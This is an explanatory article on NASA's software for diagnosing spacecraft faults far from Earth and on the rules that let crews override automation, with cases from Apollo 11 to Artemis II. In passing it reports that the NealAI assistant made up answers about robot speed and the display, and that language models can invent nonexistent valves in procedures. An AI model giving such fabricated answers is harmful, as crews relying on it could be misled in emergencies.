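The software would have to detect abnormal behavior, find the faulty part, rank the possible causes, propose a procedure, check that the procedure is safe, and explain all of this to the crew. Engineers have working tools for detecting and tracing faults they foresaw, but most of the work on unforeseen faults is still research.

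### What NASA is trying to build

NASA's Mars Campaign Office runs a program on Earth-independent operations, which means running a crewed mission without real-time help from the ground. One part of the program deals with anomalies. In December 2025 NASA asked industry what relevant technology already existed (Jamison, 2025, *NASA Issues RFI Seeking AI Technologies for Earth-Independent Space Operations*), and it posted the request again in January 2026. NASA wants crews to be able to manage without Earth "for short periods of time during mission-critical operations", not for a whole mission (NASA, 2026). The request divides the anomaly work into five projects.

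| Project | What the software would do |
|---|---|
| System diagnostics | Detect anomalies, then isolate and rank known faults |
| Fault hypothesis generation | Narrow down unknown faults and estimate how uncertain the result is |
| Procedure synthesis | Write new procedures for diagnosing, containing or fixing a fault |
| Procedure validation | Check that a new procedure does not endanger the crew or waste spares and backups |
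| Crew decision support | Give the crew what they need to choose a response |

NASA also wants estimates of how soon each possible consequence would take effect, and software that can use an astronaut's remark such as "I smell smoke". It is testing its own tools on power distribution systems, the station's urine processor and a carbon dioxide scrubber. The request describes what NASA hopes to find, not what it already has, and did not commit the agency to buying anything. Wu lists systems that can solve new, unanticipated problems as the hardest item on the agenda.

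Vera's 2025 slides assign problems first to software, then to the crew, and leave to Earth whatever can wait. This division of labor depends partly on these tools. Vera also wants astronauts to be "hypothesis generators" who supply ideas for the software to test against the data. The station's alarm record suggests why software should come first. Alarms that call for immediate action have averaged 29 a year, while only 1.7 incidents a year have needed urgent diagnosis. One failure can set off many alarms, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but most alarms evidently do not need a team of people to diagnose them.

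NASA has already automated some routine work on the International Space Station. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes software that starts up a rack of experiments after one action by an operator. It issues 59 commands, monitors 236 readings and handles some faults itself, doing the jobs of three flight controllers. Astronauts ran it successfully, although controllers still chose when to run it.

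### Noticing that something is wrong

The simplest way for software to detect a fault is to sound an alarm when a temperature or pressure leaves a fixed range. Fixed limits are easy to understand, but they miss readings that are within range yet wrong for the circumstances, such as a normal running current in a pump that should be off.

A physics model can catch that, because it predicts what each reading should be at the moment. Engineers often use a Kalman filter, which corrects its prediction a little after every reading:

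new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each reading moves the estimate. The difference in the brackets is the residual, and a large residual suggests a fault. Suppose a fan should draw 2.0 amps and its readings normally scatter by about 0.1. If the current jumps to 2.6 amps, the residual is 0.6, six times the usual scatter, so the software raises an alert.

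Slow faults are harder for the filter to catch. Suppose a worn bearing adds 0.01 amps at every reading, while the model expects the current to stay constant. The estimate rises with the current, and the residual settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.25, or 0.04 amps, which is too small to distinguish from the scatter. After 100 readings, the fan draws 3.0 amps instead of the normal 2.0, and the filter has raised no alert. A fixed limit of 2.5 amps would have caught the fault, which is a good reason to combine methods.

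Machine learning can detect faults without a physics model. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System sorts recordings of normal operation into clusters and measures how far each new set of readings is from the nearest cluster. It needs no list of faults, so it can flag one that nobody foresaw. But the readings it flags may be unusual without being dangerous. A new arrangement of equipment could look like a fault, and a ship on its first trip to Mars would often be in conditions for which there are no recordings.

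False alarms also increase with the number of readings. The station produces about 30,000 readings every ten seconds, or 259 million a day. Software that checked each one separately and raised a false alarm once in a million checks would produce about 260 false alarms a day. Designers can reduce that number by requiring several readings to agree, but then real alarms come later.

Astronauts may also have no use for an alert that comes without a diagnosis or advice. Frank reports that when NASA tried a machine-learning detector on the station's water analyzer, its alerts prompted no direct action and crews generally ignored them. NASA left the method out of its later demonstrations.

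Carbone and Loparo, in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Spacecraft Electrical Power Systems*, combine physical models with learned knowledge to find faults in a spacecraft's power supply. NASA later tested a system in which a Kalman filter produces residuals, a second program groups them, and a third, trained on labeled faults, estimates the chance that something has failed. According to agent-techport's *MCO Earth Independent Operations (EIO) Domain* (2026), an automated summary of NASA project records, the system classified known faults correctly 97.4% of the time and flagged a type of fault missing from its training 92.3% of the time. The second figure is encouraging for unforeseen faults, but it comes from one type of fault in one kind of system, and the summary is less reliable than the original paper. The crew would also still have to work out what an unfamiliar fault is after the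 software flags it.

### Tracing the fault

Much of NASA's diagnostic software, like the tool in the 2012 habitat test, works from a map of how a spacecraft's parts connect. When several devices fail together, it favors the explanation with the fewest faults. Suppose one power unit feeds a lamp directly, and feeds a pump and a fan through a shared cable. If the pump and the fan stop but the lamp stays lit, the software diagnoses a fault in the cable rather than separate faults in the pump and the fan.

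NASA's Fault Impacts Reasoner uses the same map to trace the connections from a broken part and find which equipment has lost power or its backup. The crew can then see what they would lose if something else failed, which controllers always try to work out.

The largest test of this approach used NASA's Orion capsule. The Advanced Caution and Warning System ran on a laptop, covered about 3,500 ways Orion could fail, and read about 2,500 measurements once a second. It could also answer "what if" questions about the next-worst failure. NASA ran it on data from the capsule's uncrewed first flight, and ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* reports that it used the live data reaching the ground during the flight. Flight controllers thought it would help them understand failures faster, given enough training. But the test team supplied the fault signatures and added them to data from normal operation,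 so the test shows only that the software can find faults its designers described.

That limit applies to every map of this kind. If water from a leaking pipe reached the plugs of both the pump and the fan, the software would identify the cable as the fault, because the electrical map doesn't include the pipe. The crew could then spend their time replacing a working cable. An astronaut who saw the puddle would have a better chance of finding the cause, which is the practical reason to let the crew add observations.

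NASA's Hybrid Diagnosis Engine diagnoses equipment that changes state, such as a valve that opens, closes or sticks. It uses a model to track the equipment's state as commands arrive. If the readings stop matching the model, it looks for a failure that would explain them. It needs more computing power than the connection map and, like the map, cannot diagnose failures missing from its model.

### Ranking the causes

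On January 14, 2015, an alarm on the station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking from the cooling system into the Harmony module. Software shut off the ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian part of the station. But the other expected signs of a leak were missing, and controllers traced the alarm to a faulty data-handling computer. Restarting the computer cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia.

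*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) moves this event to a ship on its way to Mars and proposes a system to handle it. The system would ask the crew whether they had noticed irritation, haze or droplets, and send a small flying robot to measure the air in the sealed module. The table uses invented probabilities to show how such a measurement changes the ranking of possible causes. It combines them with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each cause's starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that cause, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

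| Possible cause | Before the robot goes in | Chance that the robot finds no ammonia | After it finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ammonia leak | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |
| False reading | 70% | 99% | 86.4% |
| Another cooling fault | 10% | 99% | 12.3% |

Because the rescaling makes the three results add up to 100%, a cause missing from the list gets no share, and each new piece of evidence strengthens whichever listed cause fits it best, even if that fit is poor. Engineers can add a line for "none of these", but they would have to guess its starting probability. For a ship that has never flown, the other starting probabilities would be partly guesses too.

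The crew sometimes has to act on a less likely cause. Even a 1.2% chance of ammonia is too high for an astronaut to go back in without a mask. The robot may also have measured the wrong part of the module. In the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the module therefore stays sealed until an independent test shows that the cabin air is clean and the crew agrees.

The design uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language, only to talk to the crew and choose which piece of information to seek next. Conventional software keeps the official record, ranks the possible causes and carries out commands. The system can gather information using a fixed list of permitted methods, but it needs the crew's authorization for anything that changes the ship, except safety responses approved in advance.

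The team built a prototype with a talking desktop robot as the crew's contact and a second robot that drove itself to a mock equipment rack and photographed it. One complete run, from alarm to reset, worked with a simulated ammonia reading. Lopez-Francos and colleagues state that this demonstrates that the components work together, but not that crews would diagnose faults better. Ranking the possible causes was also easy in this scenario, since the true cause was on the list from the start.

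### Writing a procedure and checking it

The software looks for a stored procedure that fits the fault and, if there is none, builds one, usually with a planning program. Engineers describe each possible action by what must be true before it and what it changes. "Restart pump", for example, may require power and an open valve, and it makes the coolant flow. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a safe one without breaking any rule.

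Frank describes a test of this kind of planner on a simulated, uncrewed habitat. The software monitored 208 readings, could respond to 159 faults, and managed plans of 312 steps while the habitat ran on limited power in the dark for 55 minutes. It recalculated its plan every five minutes and whenever a fault appeared. It coped with eight test scenarios, but engineers had modeled the faults in advance. It could rearrange known actions but not invent new ones, such as using a hose from another system.

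A language model could suggest that sort of improvisation, because its training text describes many repairs. NASA lists planning aided by language models among the methods that interest it, provided it comes with "safety guardrails and verification". But a model can produce a fluent procedure that refers to a valve the ship does not have, so another program has to check every step.

Engineers can check a procedure with model checking, in which software explores every state that a model of the ship could reach while the crew follows the steps. They can also simulate the procedure many times with slightly different starting conditions. If none of N runs fails, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 divided by N, so 3,000 runs without a failure support a rate below about one in 1,000.

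Both methods test the procedure on a model of the ship. If a faulty model leads the software to a wrong diagnosis and the software then checks its repair on the same model, the repair will pass. In the 2013 cooling failure, for example, if the model had assumed the valve was in its commanded position, a procedure that sent coolant to the heat exchangers would have passed, even though it could have frozen them. Checking the repair on a separate model, preferably one written by other people, would help, but it would take more work and more onboard computing power. The check also has to finish before the fault takes effect.

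### Advising the crew

The software's advice is useful only if the crew can act on it. According to Vera, controllers deciding what to do consider the time to effect, the next-worst outcome, a common cause behind several alarms, and signs that would confirm a suspicion. Software that showed these would let an astronaut check its reasoning instead of just accepting its conclusion.

In the longest trial of such an advisor in space, which used the same water analyzer and some laptops on the station, astronauts often accepted the software's conclusion. Over seven months, crews managed the equipment on 22 occasions with software that planned the work, watched for faults and showed diagrams that crews normally do not see. The software modeled 70 faults in the analyzer. Astronauts and software together succeeded on 88% of the analyzer's tasks, for which the right answer was known.

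Frank found that crews put a lot of trust in the recommendations and were likely to follow them. This saves time if the advice is good. But engineers write the advice from what they know about the hardware before flight, and Frank warns that their mistakes "will lead the user astray". The trial used equipment that was not critical, and Houston was in touch throughout, so a wrong recommendation would have done little harm.

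Software that advises the crew can also add to their workload. Wu notes that automated systems have increased workload in unusual situations when designers neglected how people would use them. An astronaut facing 30 alarms has little attention left for a screen full of probabilities, but if the software leaves out the uncertainty, the crew cannot tell a firm diagnosis from a weak one.

### Language-model assistants in orbit

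Booz Allen, an American contractor, put a language model on the station in July 2024 so that astronauts could ask ordinary-language questions about repair manuals, SpaceNews reported. Booz Allen's *Generative AI Is Now in Space* says the main purpose was to prove that such a model could run in space. Its successor, Space Llama, built with Meta, was "fully functional" in a test on April 24, 2025, according to Reim's *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station*. Software that runs does not necessarily give correct advice. *ASTREA* (2025), a paper on using language models to control a spacecraft's temperature, says Space Llama was built to help people, not to control anything.

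The Russian crew has had GigaChat, a language model from the bank Sber, since November 2025. It helps prepare the crew's reports without a link to Earth, and the Russian space agency Roscosmos plans to use it more widely, according to *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, one of the first cosmonauts to use it, said after returning in July 2026 that the system was still in testing and not yet a real assistant, according to Sputnik's *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手* (2026). Its developers still had to adapt it to the station's noise, technical terms and mixture of Russian and English. Reports are a sensible place to start because the cosmonaut who did the work can spot errors in them.

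The best measurements come from NealAI, an assistant that German and European researchers built for an experiment in July 2025. An astronaut on the station commanded four robots in a mock Martian landscape near Munich and could type questions to the assistant, which ran on computers on the ground beside the robots. The assistant first chose which source to consult, such as the day's plan or the state of one robot, and then wrote an answer from it (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025, *NealAI*).

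In a separate test with simulated robots, one of the researchers judged 387 of NealAI's answers and found 76% correct. Accuracy depended heavily on choosing the right source. With the wrong one, NealAI got 43% of its answers right overall, but only 5% of those about the control screen. It was a small model by 2025 standards, and newer ones would probably do better.

NealAI also gave the astronaut some wrong answers. When asked which robot was fastest, it named a small four-legged one, although it had no information about speed. It made up an answer about realigning part of the display. On other questions, it correctly replied that the information was not available. The astronaut rated it from 3 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 6, with 3 for its knowledge of the mission.

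NealAI checked its own output only for relevance. The same model reread each answer, without the question, to see whether it was about the mission. This check rejected a correct answer to an arithmetic question, and it would have allowed a false statement about a robot. The real safeguard during the experiment was a researcher who could talk to the astronaut by radio.

NASA's medical assistant has not flown. Tarre (2026) reports in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* that Johnson Space Center is testing a version that needs no link to Earth. In early tests, physicians rated its diagnoses 88% accurate for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain, according to The Jerusalem Post. Flank pain is a typical symptom of a kidney stone, which Howard and Seibert fear a crew might not survive during a blackout. Physicians who could check the assistant's answers would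 be out of reach during that blackout. Three cases are also too few to show how accurate the assistant would be in general.

Researchers have only begun to test language models on decisions about spacecraft faults. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tested three models on ten scenarios and measured how often they agreed. Agreement is a poor measure of correctness, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. The models took an average of 1.96 seconds to answer, just under the two-second target. *ASTREA* describes an earlier simulation in which a language model piloted a spacecraft and performed markedly worse as the missions became more complicated.

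### What a Mars rover can show

Software already makes some decisions on Mars. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that since October 5, 2023, a program called the On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule of NASA's Perseverance rover to suit the conditions and the time each activity really takes, and that the rover now spends much less time idle. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the rover also drove 210 and 246 meters along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic and running on Earth, from the pictures and slope data human planners normally use. Tech Briefs reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The rover also has its own protection, and slides in the National Academies' *AI for Science* show it stopping short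 of a rock in 2021.

These examples show that software can plan well on another planet when it has a clear goal, a good model of the vehicle and time for people to check the result. A crewed ship in an emergency may have none of these, and it cannot always stop and wait for instructions as a rover can. The engineers who checked the drives were on Earth, so the drives are weak evidence about advice that a crew must use within 30 minutes. The onboard planner is closer to what a crew needs because it acts without waiting for approval, but it arranges activities that people chose. A crew could use similar software to check its daily schedule, which is much easier than tracing an unknown fault.

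### Who checks the advice

Normally engineers test a system before launch, its users learn when to doubt it, and experts on the ground watch it in flight. All three safeguards would be weaker if the software wrote a new procedure in response to an urgent fault near Mars. Engineers could not have tested the procedure, and the crew might lack the knowledge to judge it, which is why they would need the software. Mission control could judge it, but the answer would arrive too late.

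NASA has experience verifying automatic systems with narrower tasks. *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* (Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, 2021) covers Orion's camera-based navigation, fault management on NASA's Moon rocket and a SpaceX system that ends the flight of a rocket that has gone off course. Engineers can define correct results for each of these tasks and test for them, but they have no such definition for software that advises on unforeseen faults.

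A rough calculation shows how much testing the software would need. At the station's average rate, a Mars crew would face about four urgent anomalies in two and a half years. If the software gave good advice 90% of the time, it would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of doing so in all four. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to give good advice 98.7% of the time. To show that success rate with 95% confidence, engineers would have to test it on about 230 novel anomalies without a single mistake.

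The station and Apollo together supply only 68 such anomalies, and the developers would want to use many of them to build the software. People would have to invent the rest of the test cases, which would therefore leave out the faults nobody foresaw. The target may be too strict, because one bad answer need not be fatal and mission control could handle some of the four anomalies. Even if a lower target is enough, past flights alone cannot supply the evidence.

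Better certification methods are being developed, but for easier cases than a Mars mission. Aerospace America notes that existing standards for aircraft software, such as DO-178C, do not support certifying AI-based systems. Brat, in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, reports that NASA's team has created more than ten tools for checking autonomous systems, especially those that use machine learning. NASA also has a project on how to certify autonomous spacecraft, which was due to produce a worked example by November 2026, according to agent-techport's *TX10 — Autonomous Systems* (2026). The example is a single spacecraft near the Moon that navigates without help in normal conditions and contacts the ground when something goes wrong. A Mars crew would need software that can handle emergencies without the ground.

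Such a certification would not be enough, because a system can meet all its documented requirements and still rest on outdated assumptions, as NASA warned in a 2026 technical publication. On a flight of several years, a crew will swap parts, reroute pipes and change settings, and a diagnostic model will go out of date unless somebody records every change in it. Updating the software with data from the flight would produce a version that engineers had not tested. Frank told an audience in Arizona that NASA would not let its spacecraft learn in flight.

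Designers can still make mistakes easier to catch and less harmful. They can have the software favor actions that the crew can undo, such as closing a valve that can be reopened. They can also require it to show which reading would disprove its diagnosis, so that an astronaut can check one gauge instead of judging the whole argument. A complete record of the evidence and decisions would let mission control review them an hour later, too late for the first steps but in time for the repair.

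Tests with people would show whether crews notice bad advice. According to Wu's slides, a realistic simulation needs a failure in a critical system, a cause that is not immediately clear, time pressure and incomplete information. A simulation for testing an advisor should also include cases in which the software gives wrong advice with high confidence, because a crew that has practiced only with good advice has had no chance to learn when to doubt it.

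## When people may overrule the automation

An astronaut who distrusts a diagnostic program can ignore its advice. Software that is already steering the ship or starting an abort is harder to overrule, because the astronaut needs a control that takes precedence over the software and enough time to use it. Engineers have to build that control before launch. NASA's human-rating standard lists the functions that must have such a control and calls using it an "override".

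### What NASA requires

Four of the standard's rules divide control between the machines on board, the crew and people elsewhere.

| Rule | What the spacecraft must allow | NASA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.9 | Functions whose loss would be catastrophic work without Earth | Keeping the crew alive must not depend on a radio link |
| 4.4.1 | The crew can monitor, operate and control the craft where the mission needs it, or where this would prevent a catastrophe or an abort | Crews often make a system perform better |
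| 4.4.2 | The crew can override high-level automation by hand, unless the switch to manual control would cause a catastrophe | Automation at this level is too critical for the general rule alone |
| 4.4.3 | People outside the craft can monitor, operate and control it, on the same conditions as in 4.4.1 | The crew will sometimes be unavailable |

Rule 4.4.1 does not give astronauts a separate control for every part. In NASA's example of a rocket engine, a person probably could not work the individual valves that meter the propellant, but could control the thrust with a throttle that moves several valves at once.

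Rule 4.4.2 applies to larger decisions, such as changing the operating mode, reconfiguring equipment, or starting an automatic abort. It makes a reasonable but awkward exception for cases where switching to manual control would itself be catastrophic. The program that builds the craft and NASA's technical authorities, who check safety, engineering and health independently of the program, have to identify those cases before launch. But crews need an override mainly because designers misjudge some situations. If they misjudge the exception, they will lock the crew out of a system it needs to control.

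The requirement for flying the ship is stricter. The crew must be able to steer along any path the ship is capable of, and choosing from options offered by the automatic guidance is not enough. NASA considers the most robust design to be a separate control system that bypasses the failed one. An undamaged ship must also be easy to fly. Test pilots must rate it 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 10 means the pilot will lose control.

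The standard also requires a spacecraft to survive at least one accidental action by any operator, including a controller on Earth, even after one of its systems has failed. An override switch therefore needs a guard to prevent someone from triggering it by accident.

People outside the craft also need to be able to override its automation, according to NASA's *HR-43*, the software handbook's page on rule 4.4.3. They may have to stop an abort triggered by faulty sensor data, or stabilize a ship whose own controls have failed. The handbook also warns that a wrong or conflicting command from outside could endanger the crew, and it calls for fast communication links, especially near Earth and the Moon. Controllers could still override the automation on an empty module near Mars, but they could not stop an abort there in time.

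These rules are older than the 2023 standard. NASA copied them unchanged from an earlier directive and left adapting them to its Moon and Mars plans for a later revision. The standard's explanation of why rockets need an abort system gives the number of catastrophic failures of crewed Soyuz launches as two, but there have been three, in 1975, 1983 and 2018.

### The rules for deep space

*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out separate rules for landers, habitats, spacesuits and other crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit. Orion and its rocket stay under the earlier directive, so astronauts who move from Orion into a lunar lander come under different rules.

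The override rule is almost word for word the same in both texts. The surrounding material differs, and several of the differences help settle questions the older text leaves open.

The deep-space rules replace "autonomous" with "autonomous-from-Earth", which removes the ambiguity that led NASA's software engineers to read rule 4.3.9 more strictly than its writers may have intended. They also relax the rule in one case, letting the equipment that controls a slow-acting hazard depend on Earth if a return craft is present, because the crew can leave.

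Once a lander begins its ascent from the Moon, it must be able to finish without help from the crew or communication with anyone. Bayt explains that the crew may react too slowly or be briefly incapacitated by the acceleration. The crew must still be able to override the maneuver. This combination is a useful model for other critical functions because the machine can do the whole job if nobody responds, and a person who can respond can intervene.

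Bayt's document is also more explicit about the fault that is hardest for an override to handle, a software failure that stops every computer at once. Spacecraft usually carry several computers so that one can fail without harm, but if they all run the same program, an unexpected condition can stop them all. The crew might then have to restart the computers, which could take more time than they have. Designers can provide different software as a backup, show that there is time for a restart, or ask NASA to accept the risk. A manual control that sends its commands through the stopped computers would be useless, which is a strong reason to prefer the separate system that NASA recommends for flying.

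Bayt's list of remaining work includes deciding whether any of this is adequate for Mars. The exception for slow hazards could not carry over unchanged, because a crew near Mars may have a return craft and still be many months from home.

### Four premises

The case for letting people override automation can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Designers cannot foresee everything that will happen in flight.
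2. People on the scene can tell when the automation is wrong.
3. They can take over without making things worse.
4. Keeping them ready to take over is affordable.
5. Therefore people on the scene should be able to override the automation.

All four conditions must hold for an override to be worth having, and a condition that holds during an unhurried docking may fail during a launch. Flight history supports some of the conditions more strongly than others.

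### What designers did not foresee

In the standard itself, NASA accepts the first premise and requires protection against dangerous behavior by critical software, because it is hard to prove that a complex program will never behave dangerously.

The classic example is the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969. Nobody had mapped the site well enough to know exactly what the lunar module would come down on, and the computer was steering it toward boulders beside a large crater. Neil Armstrong saw them through the window, took over at a height of roughly 150 meters, and flew on to smoother ground, where he landed with less than a minute of hovering fuel left.

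Armstrong and the computer shared the work of this landing, though people often call it manual. Armstrong tilted the craft to move it across the ground and set how fast it should sink, while the computer adjusted the throttle to hold that speed and kept the craft steady. The computer was working properly but had no information about the boulders. Engineers have since given machines some of that kind of information. During its descent to Mars in 2021, NASA's Perseverance rover compared camera images with a stored map and chose a safe landing spot on its own. Armstrong's landing shows that people can make up for gaps in a design, which designers can fix once they know about them.

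Automation can also handle a failure its designers did not foresee, as it did during the Soyuz MS-10 launch in October 2018. About two minutes into the flight, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the core. The Russian investigation traced this to a sensor pin bent during assembly. Designers had not planned for that specific fault, but the abort system responds to effects, such as a rocket losing control, whatever the cause. It pulled the capsule clear, and Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed safely about 20 minutes after liftoff.

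A machine can deal with a problem whose cause was unforeseen if designers foresaw the effect and one response suits every cause. People are most valuable when the right response is also unclear, as it was during Starliner's approach to the space station in 2024. The capsule's software had switched off five thrusters because they were performing badly. This is a sensible way to treat one faulty thruster, but with five off, the capsule could no longer move properly in every direction. Engineers on the ground in effect reversed the software's decision by putting four of them back into use.

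### Telling when the machine is wrong

Armstrong could see boulders, but neither he nor Buzz Aldrin could judge the computer's alarms during the descent. The first, numbered 1202, meant that the computer had more work than it could finish. The astronauts asked Houston whether to abort the landing, and within about half a minute controllers told them to continue.

The controllers could answer that fast because they had wrongly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm a few weeks earlier. An engineer named Jack Garman had then listed which alarms required an abort and which did not. During the real landing, the computer dropped its less important tasks and kept flying the spacecraft.

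The crew touched down about seven minutes after the first alarm. If they had been landing on Mars at its closest to Earth, Houston's answer would have arrived less than a minute before touchdown.

A Shuttle launch in July 1985 shows an override working as NASA intends. Faulty temperature sensors caused one of Challenger's three main engines to shut down automatically on the way to orbit. When a sensor on a second engine began to fail in the same way, the controller responsible for the engines, Jenny Howard, had the crew disable the automatic shutdown. The second engine kept running and the Shuttle reached a safe orbit. Losing that engine could have destroyed the vehicle and killed the crew.

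In both flights, the person who recognized the false alarm was in Houston and knew one system extremely well. The flights therefore offer little support for the claim that people on the scene can tell a false alarm from a real one. A crew taking off from Mars would have to make a decision like Howard's without that expert help.

The Artemis II crew had to judge two alarms. A warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn, according to Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, and the pilot, Victor Glover, later said that getting it five minutes later could have changed everything. On the second-to-last day, a smoke detector went off when the capsule was about 80,000 miles from home. The commander, Reid Wiseman, told reporters it was "tense for a few minutes until we got things reconfigured", Aerospace America reports. In each case the crew could talk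 to Houston with a delay of seconds. With a long delay, a crew with 15 minutes to decide whether a leak was real would have to decide alone, or postpone the burn if the flight path allowed it.

People also become worse at noticing faults when the automation is good. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, and participants were supposed to catch it. They caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When their only task was watching the gauges, they did well in both conditions.

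This last result matters most for a spacecraft, because a crew of four will always have other work. The participants were not astronauts, and their lives did not depend on the gauges, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real crew. But a Mars ship's automation would probably run correctly for months at a time, giving the crew even more reason to stop checking it than the participants had in a half-hour laboratory session.

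NASA's rules require the ship to alert the crew to faults in critical systems, and the deep-space version requires the alert to reach astronauts anywhere on board. These alerts help when a pump breaks, but they are less useful when the alarm itself is wrong, as on Challenger, or when the software has not detected the problem.

### Taking over without making things worse

On June 25, 1997, an uncrewed Progress cargo ship hit the Russian space station Mir while Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering the ship by remote control. Cargo ships normally docked with the help of an automatic radar system made in Ukraine. Russia wanted to save the cost of that system, so it had asked Tsibliyev to test docking by hand.

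Tsibliyev steered with joysticks while watching a television picture from a camera on the approaching cargo ship. With the radar off, the screen showed no distance or speed. Mir was hard to make out against the clouds below it. Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale looked for the ship through the windows to measure its distance with a hand-held device, but it came into view too late. It struck the Spektr module and punctured the hull. The crew cut the cables running through the hatch and sealed the module off. This saved the station, but it lost a large part of its power.

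Russian officials first blamed the crew, but a fairer reading is that planners had taken away the information any pilot would need. In an earlier test in March, the camera picture had failed and the cargo ship had flown past the station. The Mir case also differs from the usual override because managers had decided to do without the automation, which had not failed.

NASA addresses this danger in the notes to its rule on manual flying, where it states that nobody can fly safely or accurately without displays, video, instruments or windows. The standard also requires that a crew be able to track an approaching uncrewed ship and order it to hold, continue or back away. In the deep-space version, the crew keeps that control through docking, until the visiting ship is fully part of the combined vehicle.

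Starliner went better. Butch Wilmore had trained for years to fly it, had working instruments, and held the capsule near the station by hand while thrusters dropped out. His flying gave the engineers time, but he could not restore the lost thrusters himself. He told Ars Technica in 2025 that he had to let go of the controls so that Houston could reset the thrusters. NASA later decided that it did not trust them enough to bring the crew home in Starliner, and the capsule landed in September 2024 with nobody aboard, flown by its software.

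Wilmore had been following the approach closely before taking over. A sudden handover to someone who has not been following is more dangerous. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the crew never understood what had happened. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

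Hainley, Duda and colleagues studied handovers from autopilot to pilot in a simulated lunar lander in *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013). Participants began with the autopilot flying, then switched to modes in which they did varying amounts of the steering. The experimenters measured how well they flew, and used side tasks to measure their spare attention and how well they kept track of the landing. As participants took over more of the steering, their workload rose and they knew less about the rest of the flight.

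The simulator did not move and nobody was in danger, so the experiment probably understates the strain of a real takeover. It still supports the rule of giving a person only as much control as they need. Armstrong's landing followed this rule. He had to choose a landing spot by eye, while the computer continued to hold the rate of descent.

### The cost of staying ready

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when people are kept as a backup, designers automate the routine work and leave the operator the rare, difficult cases. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases with skills that have faded from lack of practice.

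Some manual flying skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and move the controls well, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step, and recognizing an instrument failure.

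If astronauts are similar, a Mars pilot might still hold the ship steady after six months but struggle to notice a false sensor reading. Joystick practice alone would not train pilots to spot such errors, the skill an override depends on most.

Weightlessness also impairs astronauts' ability to operate a vehicle, a problem airline pilots do not face. Moore, Dilda and colleagues tested eight astronauts for *Long-Duration Spaceflight Adversely Affects Post-Landing Operator Proficiency* (2019). On the day they returned from about six months on the space station, the astronauts were markedly worse at operating a simulated vehicle than before the flight, and worse at doing two things at once. They had recovered when tested again a few days later. A Mars crew might have to take over the descent at the end of the trip, with no such time to recover. The effect might be smaller on Mars, however, because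 its gravity is only about 38% as strong as the Earth gravity the eight astronauts returned to.

Artemis II offers the most recent evidence on hand-flying. Software does most of Orion's piloting, including the large engine burns, but the crew can take the controls. About three hours after launch on April 1, 2026, Orion turned itself around and stopped about 300 feet from its rocket's spent upper stage, according to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors*. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the crew then flew toward and away from the stage by hand for about 70 minutes before an automatic burn took Orion clear.

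Glover flew, Wiseman ran the procedures, and Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen watched the stage through the window and tracked its distance. Mir's crew had tried to do the same in 1997 but could not find their target.

Koch and Hansen then flew Orion for 41 minutes on the fourth day, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. They compared two thruster modes, one that controls all six ways a ship can move and turn and one that controls only three. Wiseman and Glover were due to repeat the test later in the flight. Carreau's *Earth-bound Artemis Crew Tests Spacesuits, Manual Piloting Control* reports more manual piloting on the way home.

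Glover said that Orion "flew better than the sim in all areas", Aerospace America reports. Wiseman said that it "handled incredibly well", according to David (2026), in *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*. Their praise fits with years of preparation. *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking* describes a series of piloting assessments that NASA started early in the design, so that engineers could still correct handling problems.

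NASA's updates during the flight include the pilots' impressions but no Cooper-Harper ratings. More importantly, all of this flying was planned. The ship was working normally, the pilots knew when their turn would come, and they had been in a simulator not long before. The tests are good evidence that Orion is easy to fly by hand, but only weakly indicate how someone who was asleep a minute earlier would handle an unexpected takeover months into a flight.

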